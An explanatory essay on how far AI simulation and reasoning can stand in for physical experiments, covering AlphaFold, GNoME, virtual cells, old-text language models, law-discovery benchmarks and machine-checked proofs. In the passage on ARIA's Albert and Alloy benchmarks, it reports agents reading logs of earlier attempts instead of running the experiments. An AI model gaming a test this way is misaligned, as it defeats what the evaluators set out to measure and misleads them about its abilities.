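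The networks add their own errors. Bowen Deng and colleagues found that three networks widely used for solids underestimated the forces on atoms pushed away from their resting positions, because the training data mostly covered atoms near those positions. Further training on a little extra DFT data corrected much of the error.

The postcard argument also leaves out the starting conditions. The same laws govern a healthy cell and a cancerous one, but the cells differ in which atoms are where. Nobody could derive the human genome from the Schrödinger equation, because evolution could have gone differently under the same equation. Someone has to sequence it from actual cells. Sequencing needn't be an experiment, but it is a measurement, and more computing power can't replace it.

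### AlphaFold

A learned simulator can also predict results from records of earlier results, without using physical laws. AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It compares the sequence with related ones from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so these paired mutations are clues to the shape. As Duraisamy notes, AlphaFold doesn't model the physical process of folding.

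The 2021 version of AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, where researchers have deposited structures since 1971. Researchers usually determine a structure by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them, or by freezing the protein and imaging it with an electron microscope. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published more than 200 million predicted structures. Decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, while AlphaFold gave confident predictions for 58%.

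For many purposes, researchers use these predictions instead of measuring a protein's structure, and crystallographers also use them to interpret new X-ray data. But Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental structures in 2023 and concluded that they "do not replace experimental structure determination". Predicted structures typically differed from measured ones by about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 0.6 ångströms between two measurements of the same protein in different crystals.

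AlphaFold is less dependable for proteins with few known relatives, and it wasn't designed to predict whether a single mutation will stop a protein from folding. It also predicts a single shape for proteins that may take several. In a study of 98 proteins that switch between two different folds, about 94% of its predictions matched one fold and missed the other. Many stretches of human protein have no fixed shape, and for these AlphaFold can only report low confidence. Biologists can use the low scores to see where an experiment is still worth doing.

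### GNoME's crystals

DeepMind's GNoME, published in 2023, searched for new crystals. The program generated candidates, largely by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimated their energies. The researchers then checked the promising ones with DFT and used the results to train the network further. A crystal counted as stable if no mixture of competing compounds made from the same elements had a lower energy. The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable when compared with crystals in earlier databases. When the researchers also compared the new structures with each other, about 380,000 remained stable.

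Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the 380,000 stable structures, or about 0.2%. That is some evidence that the calculations work, but we can't infer much from it about the rest. The calculated energies apply at absolute zero, and a low energy doesn't mean that anyone can find a way to make the compound. A heated mixture may form a different compound.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials. In others, the program had arranged elements in a regular pattern where a real crystal would mix them at random, so the compound would probably be a known one. Thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Critics also questioned the novelty of the results from A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley that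 tried to make predicted compounds.

GNoME is therefore better evidence that AI can speed up calculations than that it can replace making materials. AlphaFold predicted the structures of proteins that exist, and in its 2020 test, experimenters had already determined those structures but not published them. Most of GNoME's crystals have no experimental result to compare with.

### Virtual cells

A virtual cell is a model meant to predict how a living cell will respond to a change, such as switching off a gene or adding a drug. A human cell has around 100 trillion atoms, far too many to simulate from the laws of physics, so researchers instead train neural networks on measurements of which genes are active in millions of individual cells.

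In a 2025 paper, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven of these models. One test used data from an experiment in which researchers had switched on 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models had to predict the effects of the pairs, and their predictions were compared with those of a simple rule that adds the separately measured effects of the two genes. If one gene raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units and the other lowers it by 0.5, the rule predicts a rise of 1.5. None of the models beat this rule, even though it ignores all interactions between the genes.

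One likely reason is the training data. One of the models, scGPT, was trained on 33 million cells, most of them unaltered, and observing unaltered cells can't in general show what an intervention will do. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released a model called State, which was trained on over 100 million cells that experimenters had altered, as well as on unaltered ones. Arc reported that State outperformed simple baselines on large datasets. Researchers at Shift Bioscience have also argued that common accuracy measures make good models look no better than uninformative guesses, and that better measures show an advantage.

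Virtual cells will probably still need experiments, however the dispute about measures is settled. State improved partly by using data from a great many experiments, and even the simple rule requires measuring the effect of each gene on its own.

### Whether AI's main use is to reduce experiments

Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at Caltech, makes the most ambitious case for simulation in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (2026). She argues that science already has more ideas than it can test, so an AI that proposes thousands of hypotheses makes the queue for the laboratory longer. Since most hypotheses fail, an AI that can predict which will succeed is more valuable. She thinks a model can't learn to do this from text alone and must learn from physical data and equations. *Neural Operators for Accelerating Scientific Simulations and Design* (Azizzadenesheli,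 Kovachki and colleagues, 2023), which she co-wrote, makes a similar argument.

Suppose that one in 1,000 candidate compounds works, and that such a model selects 90% of those that work and 1% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 compounds, it would select 90 that work and 999 that don't. The laboratory would then need about 12 tests for each success instead of 1,000. But about 11 out of 12 selected compounds would still fail, so the laboratory would still have to test them.

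Anandkumar's own method is the neural operator, a kind of network that learns to turn one continuous function into another, such as the shape of a pipe into the flow of liquid through it. Researchers train it on solutions from a conventional simulator, and can also penalise it during training for answers that violate the known equations. Unlike an ordinary network tied to one grid, it can give answers at any resolution. She says neural operators are often 10,000 to a million times faster than conventional methods.

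Her clearest example is a catheter, a tube that carries fluid into or out of the body. Bacteria can swim up it against the flow and cause infections. Her team used a neural operator to find an internal shape that would stop them, and the new design cut contamination by a factor of about 100. The team needed only one set of physical experiments to confirm the design, instead of the usual cycle of building and testing. But the simulation relied on knowledge of how bacteria swim, which people had learned by watching them.

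The main objection is that a model's own results can't show whether it is accurate outside the range of the data used to validate it. Two models can agree on every case checked so far and still disagree about a new kind of case, so their past accuracy doesn't show which to trust. Duraisamy warns that large models' uncertainty estimates may also be too low in unfamiliar conditions. He suggests checking whether several models disagree. This helps, but models trained on the same records can all make the same mistake.

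FourCastNet, a weather model whose development Anandkumar led, was trained on about 40 years of weather records and produces forecasts tens of thousands of times faster than conventional methods. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues retrained it after removing all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the data. It forecast ordinary weather about as well as before, so its general accuracy didn't reveal that it couldn't accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there to some extent, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

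Anandkumar accepts that purely data-driven models extrapolate badly, so she proposes checking their answers against the laws of physics. This is a good approach where the equations are known, because checking a proposed solution is usually much easier than finding it. But the check only confirms that the answer solves the equations. It can't show that the equations include everything that matters, such as a chemical in the catheter's wall that changes how bacteria behave. She claims that fewer experiments are needed, and the catheter supports that, but it doesn't show that the last experiment was unnecessary.

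### Robots trained in simulation

Robot control is one of the best examples of training in simulation that works in the real world. In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a large dog. The controller learned to walk and run by trial and error on a simulated robot, then made the real one run about 25% faster than its previous record.

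The mechanics of rigid bodies is well understood, but the robot's motors were hard to model because friction, springs and electronic delays affect the force at each joint. The team moved the real legs for less than four minutes and recorded over a million measurements from the 12 joints. They trained a small neural network on these data to predict the forces, and put it in the simulator. When they used a motor model worked out by hand instead, the real robot's legs shook violently.

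They also varied the simulated robot's masses and dimensions during training so that the controller would work even if the real robot differed slightly from the design. This technique, called domain randomisation, is useful when the starting conditions are uncertain but their likely range is known.

Racing drones needed a similar correction. In 2023 a team at the University of Zurich reported that its drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. It had learned to fly in simulation, and the team then used about 50 seconds of real flight to correct errors in the simulator.

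These calibrations were very short, but the simulator only had to be roughly right, because a walking robot measures its joints hundreds of times a second and can correct a small error at the next step. A chemist who calculates a reaction barrier has no measurements to correct the result with unless somebody runs the reaction.

### When simulation is enough

A calculation can take the place of a physical test when four conditions hold:

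1. The laws that govern the system are known, including every effect large enough to change the answer.
2. Someone can afford to solve them, or an approximation with a small enough error.
3. The starting conditions are known, or the answer is the same across their likely range.
4. Earlier measurements have validated the method on similar cases.

The path of a space probe meets all four conditions, so nobody launches a trial probe to test a planned route to Mars. Drug binding often fails the second condition, and a cell fails the first three. AlphaFold shows that the first condition isn't always essential, because enough records of similar cases can replace a law. Predictions made this way depend even more on the fourth condition.

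"Similar" here means similar in whatever affects the answer, and judging that takes knowledge of the system. The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, after more than 1,000 of them. For decades afterwards, it certified its existing warheads using simulations and laboratory experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. The old tests could validate those simulations because they had included the same warhead designs. Simulations of a radically new design would use the same physical laws and computers, but there would be much weaker grounds for trusting the results.

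## Tests of whether AI finds laws in the data it is given

Simulators run on laws or records that people have supplied. Researchers have begun to test whether an AI can find a law for itself in existing data. Some train language models only on old books and papers to see whether the models arrive at discoveries made later. Others hide a law in simulated data and check whether the AI recovers it.

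### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of this kind at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein had by 1915. He would consider a system that passed this test to be artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

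If a system passed, we would know that the theory could be reached from the records of 1911 with enough thought, but not that science could have done without experiments, because those records include many experimental results. Other discoveries might also work differently, since Hassabis chose one known to have been made mostly by thinking about existing results.

In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about four degrees above absolute zero and found that its electrical resistance vanished. Some physicists had expected the resistance of metals to level off at such temperatures, and Lord Kelvin had thought it would rise without limit. An AI system trained on earlier texts could have listed the possibilities, but it's hard to see how it could have worked out from those texts which was right.

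A failure would be even weaker evidence about whether experiments are needed. Einstein succeeded with much the same records, so the cause would probably be the system or its training, not the data.

A more detailed version of the test would be more informative. A committee picks a past discovery without telling the system's builders which one, and gives the system the knowledge that came before it. The system can then request experiments, and a team of experts provides any result that scientists had at the time or could have obtained with the methods of the day. If the system designs an experiment that goes beyond those methods, the team has someone carry it out. The requests would indicate which new measurements the AI needed, although it might ask for some that it didn't. The experts would also have to explain the problem without revealing which clues turned out to matter.

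Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that it shouldn't know about yet. This avoids the need for a model trained on old text, but the model's answer can be graded only if somebody has already confirmed the discovery. Quantum gravity has no confirmed answer. In Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a theoretical physicist points out that people have already built several sophisticated theories of it but lack the experimental evidence to choose between them. An AI might produce a better theory, but testing it would still require data that nobody has collected.

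### Language models trained on old text

Telling a modern model to answer as if it were in an earlier year, such as 1911, doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments*. Further training on old texts doesn't remove it either. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) took Qwen2.5, which has seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and trained it further on astronomy from before Copernicus. The share of its answers that supported a moving Earth or a central Sun fell from 21% to 3%. But one of the remaining answers, though written in old-fashioned prose, still explained the Sun's yearly path through the zodiac by the motion of the Earth.

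Researchers therefore train models from scratch. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained the 3.3-billion-parameter GPT-1900, also known as Machina Mirabilis, on 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. He then trained it further on physics texts and sample conversations. Finally, he used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train it to reason about observations that 19th-century physics couldn't explain. According to the model's documentation, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, these include the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the radiation from hot bodies and radioactive decay.

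Philip Ball described several of these attempts in a 2026 feature in *Nature*, which *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) recounts in Chinese. The results were poor. When asked about the photoelectric effect, GPT-1900 once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the light quanta Einstein proposed in 1905. But it usually failed, imitating the phrasing of old physics texts without following the physics. Hla himself concluded that the model was too small to reason properly, though he saw glimpses of intuition in it.

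Even the glimpses are weak evidence, because the model had a lot of help. A physicist in 1900 had many unexplained observations to choose from, and Hla chose ones for the prompts that later led to new physics. He also gave the model the starting point of general relativity, Einstein's thought experiment about gravity and acceleration in a closed lift. The reward may also have given the model hints, since anyone who grades answers about the photoelectric effect today knows the right explanation. The documentation for one version reports a physics score of 0.58 without defining the scale. Hla took that version from the point in training where the score peaked, so some of the score may be luck.

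Two other models have later cut-off dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. Luo and colleagues compared all three models on multiple-choice school science questions, and on explaining and correctly dating historical events from before their cut-offs.

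| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Science questions right | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 24% | 6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 28% | 6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 52% | – |

Most of the science questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-1900 did no better than that, and TypewriterLM did only slightly better. Some of the questions may involve science or wording that these models never saw, but a model at this level could hardly be expected to rediscover a theory of gravity, so its failure to do so isn't evidence about whether the texts contained enough information.

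Hassabis's test won't work on Talkie, because general relativity was already 15 years old by 1930. Levine and colleagues want to test instead whether such models can arrive at later inventions and theories, like the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. So far they have tried a simpler test, in which they showed Talkie some programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write new ones. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. For one problem, it turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is far simpler than coming up with a new theory, but it suggests that Talkie had grasped what an inverse is.

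Later knowledge also leaks into these models. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, and an earlier version could describe Franklin Roosevelt's laws of the 1930s. TypewriterLM could answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these answers to journal volumes from long after 1913, which had passed the date filter because libraries may list a journal under the year it began. The same mistake could let later volumes of a physics journal into the training data.

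Leaks were rare in Luo and colleagues' tests, where no model showed knowledge of more than 1% of the events after its cut-off. But a low average isn't much reassurance for a test of one discovery, because a single stray paragraph about curved space could give the answer away. Modern models can also influence the later stages of training. Levine and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's model, to judge Talkie's replies, and an earlier version of Talkie trained this way wrote in lists like a web article. GPT-1900 learned to converse from answers that a modern model had written. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this by limiting TypewriterLM's sample answers to words from the old documents and a short list of common words like "the".

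The training texts may also leave out what Einstein read. TypewriterLM's texts are in English, and about 98% come from Harvard's library. Papers of the Royal Society make up only 0.13%. Talkie's texts are mostly English too. German was the main language of theoretical physics at the time, so a fair test would need training texts that include the German journals.

Models trained only on old text will be hard to scale up, because the amount of text written by 1911 is fixed. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of pre-1931 text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far weaker than the best models of 2026. Poor scans make the shortage worse. In the team's experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic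 cleaning raised that figure to 70%.

De Bernardis also ran a test based on an older scientific revolution, to see whether either of two models would suggest that the Earth moves. He trained the first, a very small model with 110 million parameters, on general English texts, after filtering out passages about the Earth's orbit, Copernicus and related subjects. He then made the second by training the first further on ancient and medieval astronomy, which put a stationary Earth at the centre of the universe.

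An AI judge found mentions of a moving Earth in 8.3% of the first version's answers and 5.7% of the second's. If the models had been reasoning from astronomy, the second version, which had studied it, should have done so more often. About 94% of the answers were only partly coherent. In one, a confused passage about Saturn and the zodiac included the claim that the Earth turns on its axis.

The idea could also have come from the texts. The general collection included fairly recent books, and a keyword filter can miss indirect references. The collection also included Ptolemy's *Almagest* and Aristotle's *On the Heavens*, which both discuss a moving Earth. Ptolemy argues against the view that the Earth rotates, and Aristotle reports that the Pythagoreans thought it moved. Unless the filter removed those passages, the model could have repeated a theory that Ptolemy and Aristotle had rejected.

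### A network that predicted orbits without Newton's law

When data is simulated, researchers know exactly which law produced it and what the AI has seen. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a neural network on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The network learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately.

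This didn't show that it had found the law, because Kepler's ellipses also predict the planets' positions, without reference to a gravitational force. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised an "inductive bias probe", which tests what kind of rule a network tends to apply when it generalises from a few examples. They trained the network further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet, using a small sample of correct answers. A network that already represented the masses and distances, and used them as Newton did, should need only a few examples to get the other forces right.

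The network's predictions were wrong. To see what rule it was following, the researchers ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found nothing like Newton's formula in the predictions. Instead, it found a different incorrect formula for each sample of solar systems. One used the cosine of a cosine of a single mass and left out distance. When the researchers gave a simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search did recover Newton's law, which shows that the search could detect it.

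The experiment shows that accurate prediction is poor evidence of having found a law. The law can be recovered from such data, though. In 2022, Pablo Lemos and colleagues had already used a neural network and a formula search to recover Newton's law of gravitation from about 30 years of the real motions of the Sun, planets and larger moons. They didn't give the network the masses, but they did build in the assumptions that force equals mass times acceleration, that every force has an equal and opposite reaction, and that the laws are the same in every place and direction.

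A model that has a law available in some form can still fail the probe if it doesn't connect the law with the numbers it is given. Vafa and colleagues tried a version of the probe on general-purpose language models from 2025, which had surely read Newton's law of gravitation many times, and these failed too. A current model that could write and run programs might test the inverse-square law along with other candidates. Even if it succeeded, it might only have recognised a familiar problem.

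The choice of which quantities to measure also matters. WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026) reports that fairly simple AI methods, given data on dozens of particles discovered in the 1950s and 1960s, found patterns that had taken physicists decades to identify. But a table of particles lists properties that physicists had already decided were worth measuring, and choosing them was part of the original discovery. Mullainathan suggests judging AI systems on how simple their theories are and how much they explain, as well as on how well they predict.

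### Letting the AI choose its experiments

In other tests, the AI can decide which data to collect from a simulated world. In Gravity-Bench, which Nolan Koblischke and colleagues introduced in 2025, an AI studies two simulated stars orbiting each other. It might have to work out their masses, or whether the force between them departs from Newton's law. In one version it gets a full table of the stars' positions, and in another it chooses when to observe them, up to 100 times.

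The models did better with the full table than when they chose their own observations. They often stopped before using all the observations they were allowed, although 100 well-chosen ones were enough to solve the problems. The comparison isn't a fair test of whether choosing data helps, because the full table also contains far more data. Comparing the AI's 100 observations with 100 random ones would isolate the effect of choosing. The AI also can't experiment in this world, because it controls only when it looks, much like an astronomer.

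BoxingGym, from Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025), directly measures how well an AI chooses experiments. It has ten simulated environments, based on models from fields like psychology and ecology. The researchers calculate the expected information gain of each experiment the AI chooses, and compare it with that of other experiments the AI could have run. The AI then explains what it found to a second AI, which uses the explanation to make predictions. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, was weak at both tasks, and giving it an explicit statistical model didn't reliably help.

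*NewtonBench* (2025), by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, lets the AI intervene in a simulation by setting inputs, such as two masses and the distance between them, and observing the result. Its 324 problems cover 12 areas of physics. The researchers altered the familiar laws, for example by making gravity weaken with a different power of distance, so that a model that only reproduced the textbook law would get the wrong answer.

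The best of the 11 models tested could often find simple altered laws. They did much worse when the law was one part of a more complicated system, or when the researchers added even slight noise to the measurements. Access to a tool for running programs helped the weaker models but could hurt the stronger ones. The stronger models tended to fit a formula to the data they had and stop exploring too early, so they didn't make full use of their freedom to choose informative experiments.

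All three benchmarks were first run on models that are now well behind the best. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA (2026), has since built two more, Albert and Alloy, in which AI agents have to rediscover the rules of hidden simulated worlds. In early runs, some agents found logs from previous attempts and tried to read those instead of running new experiments. This defeats the purpose of the benchmark, though it would be sensible in real research, where reading a colleague's results usually takes less effort than repeating the work.

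The scoring on such tests needs care. For Albert, ARIA runs each model three times in each world and counts only the best run. A model with a 40% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in three with probability:

1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, or about 78%

A laboratory can't pick the best of three theories in this way unless it can tell which one is right. For Alloy, ARIA makes 50 attempts with each model, which also shows how much that model's performance varies.

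Simulated worlds are easier than real ones in other ways. The designers have already decided what the AI can vary and measure, and they know that a fairly short rule produces the results. A biologist studying a cell has to choose which of thousands of molecules to look at, and may find that no instrument can measure one of them yet.

### Whether the data for general relativity were too scarce

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, predicts that current language models would fail Hassabis's test even with perfect training texts. Tom Zahavy works at Google DeepMind himself. His argument depends on a distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from given assumptions. Induction finds a general rule in many examples. Abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling, perhaps from a single case. The argument then runs as follows:

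1. Induction needs data that the existing theory predicts badly. In 1907, when Einstein began, Newton's theory fitted almost everything, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet.
2. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would therefore have had almost no errors to learn from.
3. Deduction couldn't supply the theory's starting assumptions, because it has to begin from assumptions.
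4. So Einstein must have used abduction, and he did it by imagining what a falling person would feel. Language models have no such experience to draw on, so they are "structurally incapable" of the same step.

History gives the first step some support. Data often fit more than one theory, even when they show that something is wrong. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that objects moving through it become shorter in the direction of travel, which would cancel the expected signal. Einstein's special relativity explained the same result without the ether.

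But the data were less scarce than Zahavy suggests. He counts the precise tests showing that all materials fall at the same rate as evidence that Newton's theory was in good shape. In that theory, an object's weight and its resistance to being pushed are separate properties that happen to be proportional. Suppose that, before any test, the ratio between them for a new material could have been anything from 0.5 to 1.5, so that the chance of finding it within a billionth of 1 was 2 in a billion. A theory that requires the ratio to be exactly 1 would then gain about 29 bits of support from each material tested. Newtonians could get the same support by adding the equality as an extra assumption, so this doesn't establish that space is curved, but the experiments did reveal a striking fact that needed an explanation.

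Zahavy acknowledges that Newton's theory also conflicted with special relativity, and thinks an AI searching the literature could have noticed the conflict. A system trying to find the shortest description of all known physics, not only the planets, would have had a reason to replace Newton's theory even though it predicted well. Zahavy replies that such a system might adopt a small patch instead of a theory that makes things more complicated before it makes them simpler. This is a reasonable worry about how a real system would search, but it doesn't show that the data were insufficient, because a more complete search would compare the finished theories.

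The data also helped to choose between the replacement theories. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a theory of gravity that was simpler than Einstein's and agreed with special relativity. In its later form, it also predicted that all materials fall alike. A system given only texts up to 1911, as in Hassabis's test, could well have settled on this theory. But it predicts that Mercury's orbit turns in the wrong direction, so an existing observation counted heavily against it even before the eclipse of 1919.

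Zahavy's claim about language models is too strong as well. He says that the puzzles in ARC, which require working out a hidden rule from a few examples, call for an abductive leap, but the best models were already solving most of the original puzzles when he wrote. In May 2026 an AI also refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Mullainathan calls this a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, though it mostly combined ideas that mathematicians had already published. These results make a fixed barrier less likely, though they don't amount to inventing general relativity.

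If Zahavy is right about Einstein, an AI wouldn't need a laboratory to take the same step. He proposes giving it an interactive simulated world where it could act out thought experiments, such as cutting the cable of a lift. But the simulation would already have to contain the relevant physics. Gold and wood would fall at the same rate in a simulated lift only if programmers had built that in or the simulation had learned it from videos. Einstein's thought experiment also depended on gold and wood falling at the same rate. If Loránd Eötvös had found that gold falls slightly faster, someone in a closed lift could have told gravity from acceleration by dropping one of each.

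## Which AI discoveries depended on a physical test

Researchers can grade an AI on finding a law they hid in simulated data because they already know the answer. If an AI proposes something nobody knows, somebody has to check whether it's true. A computer can often do most of that checking in mathematics, but in biology people have so far had to do it in a laboratory.

### Mathematical proofs

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it hadn't released. Many came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI said the results without such a proof could contain errors.

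A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the axioms or from something already proved. As SiliconANGLE (2026) said of ten earlier results from OpenAI, this means nobody has to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

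A cheap, reliable checker makes it worthwhile to generate huge numbers of proof attempts, even if nearly all are wrong. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct and each costs $2 to produce. A correct proof then costs about $2,000 if each check costs a cent, but about $500,000 if an expert charges $500 to read each attempt. Experts also miss mistakes, and one who approved only 1% of the wrong proofs would approve about ten for every correct one. Lean's kernel almost never passes a wrong proof. Lean also reports which step failed, so the AI can repair it and try again.

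OpenAI was less certain in February 2026, when it tried a model on the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says that proofs in such specialised fields are hard to verify without expert review. At first, OpenAI thought its proof of the second problem was probably right, but it later accepted that the proof was wrong.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) sets a harder and more systematic test. Thomas Bloom picked 68 of the most difficult and interesting problems from 652 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, in a single attempt, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It can use a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers but has no internet access. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

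Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. These attempts didn't have to keep to the $300 budget, so the rise from two to 17 doesn't measure how much the models had improved. Epoch's software checks that each submission proves the exact statement it was meant to prove, because otherwise an AI could pass by proving an easier one.

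On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how they divided the work. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, and found a substitute for a technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Claude then worked out crucial parts of the argument that Alpöge admits he hasn't yet mastered.

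The Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof within a day, after running several independent checkers. They also certified that the statement it proves is the real Riemann hypothesis. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, according to the mathematician James Maynard, no human yet fully understands it. Mathematicians could therefore confirm the result without fully understanding the proof or making any physical measurements.

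Biology rarely has a check like this. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, says in SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* that biology often has no single, unambiguous source of truth to train a model on.

### Answers already in the literature

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, whose website lists the problems, replied that he had marked them "open" only because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers, not produced new ones. The search was still useful, and anyone could confirm the results by reading the papers.

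Don Swanson hypothesized that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's syndrome after combining papers that didn't individually contain the answer. In 1989, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a trial in which they gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which, and timed how long cold took to bring on an attack.

Among patients whose Raynaud's wasn't caused by another disease, the typical time before an attack rose from 31 minutes to 47 with fish oil. The researchers could no longer trigger an attack in five of the 11 fish oil patients who had one in the first test, compared with one of nine who took olive oil. If fish oil made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about 12% of the time, so the evidence is modest. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease didn't benefit. The trial therefore supported the hypothesis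 for only some patients, a limit that Swanson couldn't have found by combining the papers.

A more recent example comes from Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that Google introduced in 2025 to generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria. These pieces build their own protein shells but lack the tail that a virus uses to inject DNA into a cell. Co-Scientist generated five hypotheses about how they could spread so widely. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that they borrow tails from many different viruses, which Penadés's team had already confirmed in experiments it hadn't published.

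The team had given Co-Scientist its own 2023 paper showing that such DNA can take tails from viruses, so the AI had a head start on the problem that some reports said it had solved in two days and the team in a decade. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything was already published, but in different bits. That makes it the same kind of discovery as Swanson's. All five hypotheses seemed reasonable, and only the experiments showed that the top one was correct.

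### Drugs tested on cells

Google's researchers also asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. It drew on published research and a list of approved drugs, and experts reviewed its suggestions. In laboratory tests described in the 2025 preprint, three of five suggested drugs slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. The tests also covered three drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukaemia, and one of them worked.

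One of the three successes in the first group was binimetinib, an approved cancer drug. Doctors had already tried it in patients with this kind of leukaemia, and few had responded. The laboratory test could therefore rule out some of the AI's suggestions but could not show that the rest would help patients.

Gary Peltz at Stanford tested drugs for liver scarring on lab-grown liver tissue. Some were aimed at three targets that Co-Scientist had suggested, and two were drugs he had chosen himself. Drugs for two of the AI's three targets reduced the scarring, and neither of his own choices did. With so few drugs tested, the difference may have been luck. Another scientist told *New Scientist* that researchers already knew the drugs could counter scarring.

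Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, did more of the analysis after each test. Clinical Laboratory International describes it as a set of agents that search the literature, interpret laboratory data and propose follow-up experiments. Its task was to find a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After reading published papers, Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris, and ranked 30 drugs that might do so.

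FutureHouse's researchers tested drugs from the list on cultured eye cells, with untreated cells as a control. One drug increased the uptake of debris. Robin analysed the results and proposed related drugs, including ripasudil, a glaucoma treatment used in Japan, which also increased uptake. Robin also proposed measuring which genes had changed their activity. One of them codes for a protein that pumps fats out of cells, which suggested a possible explanation for the increased uptake that wasn't part of the original idea.

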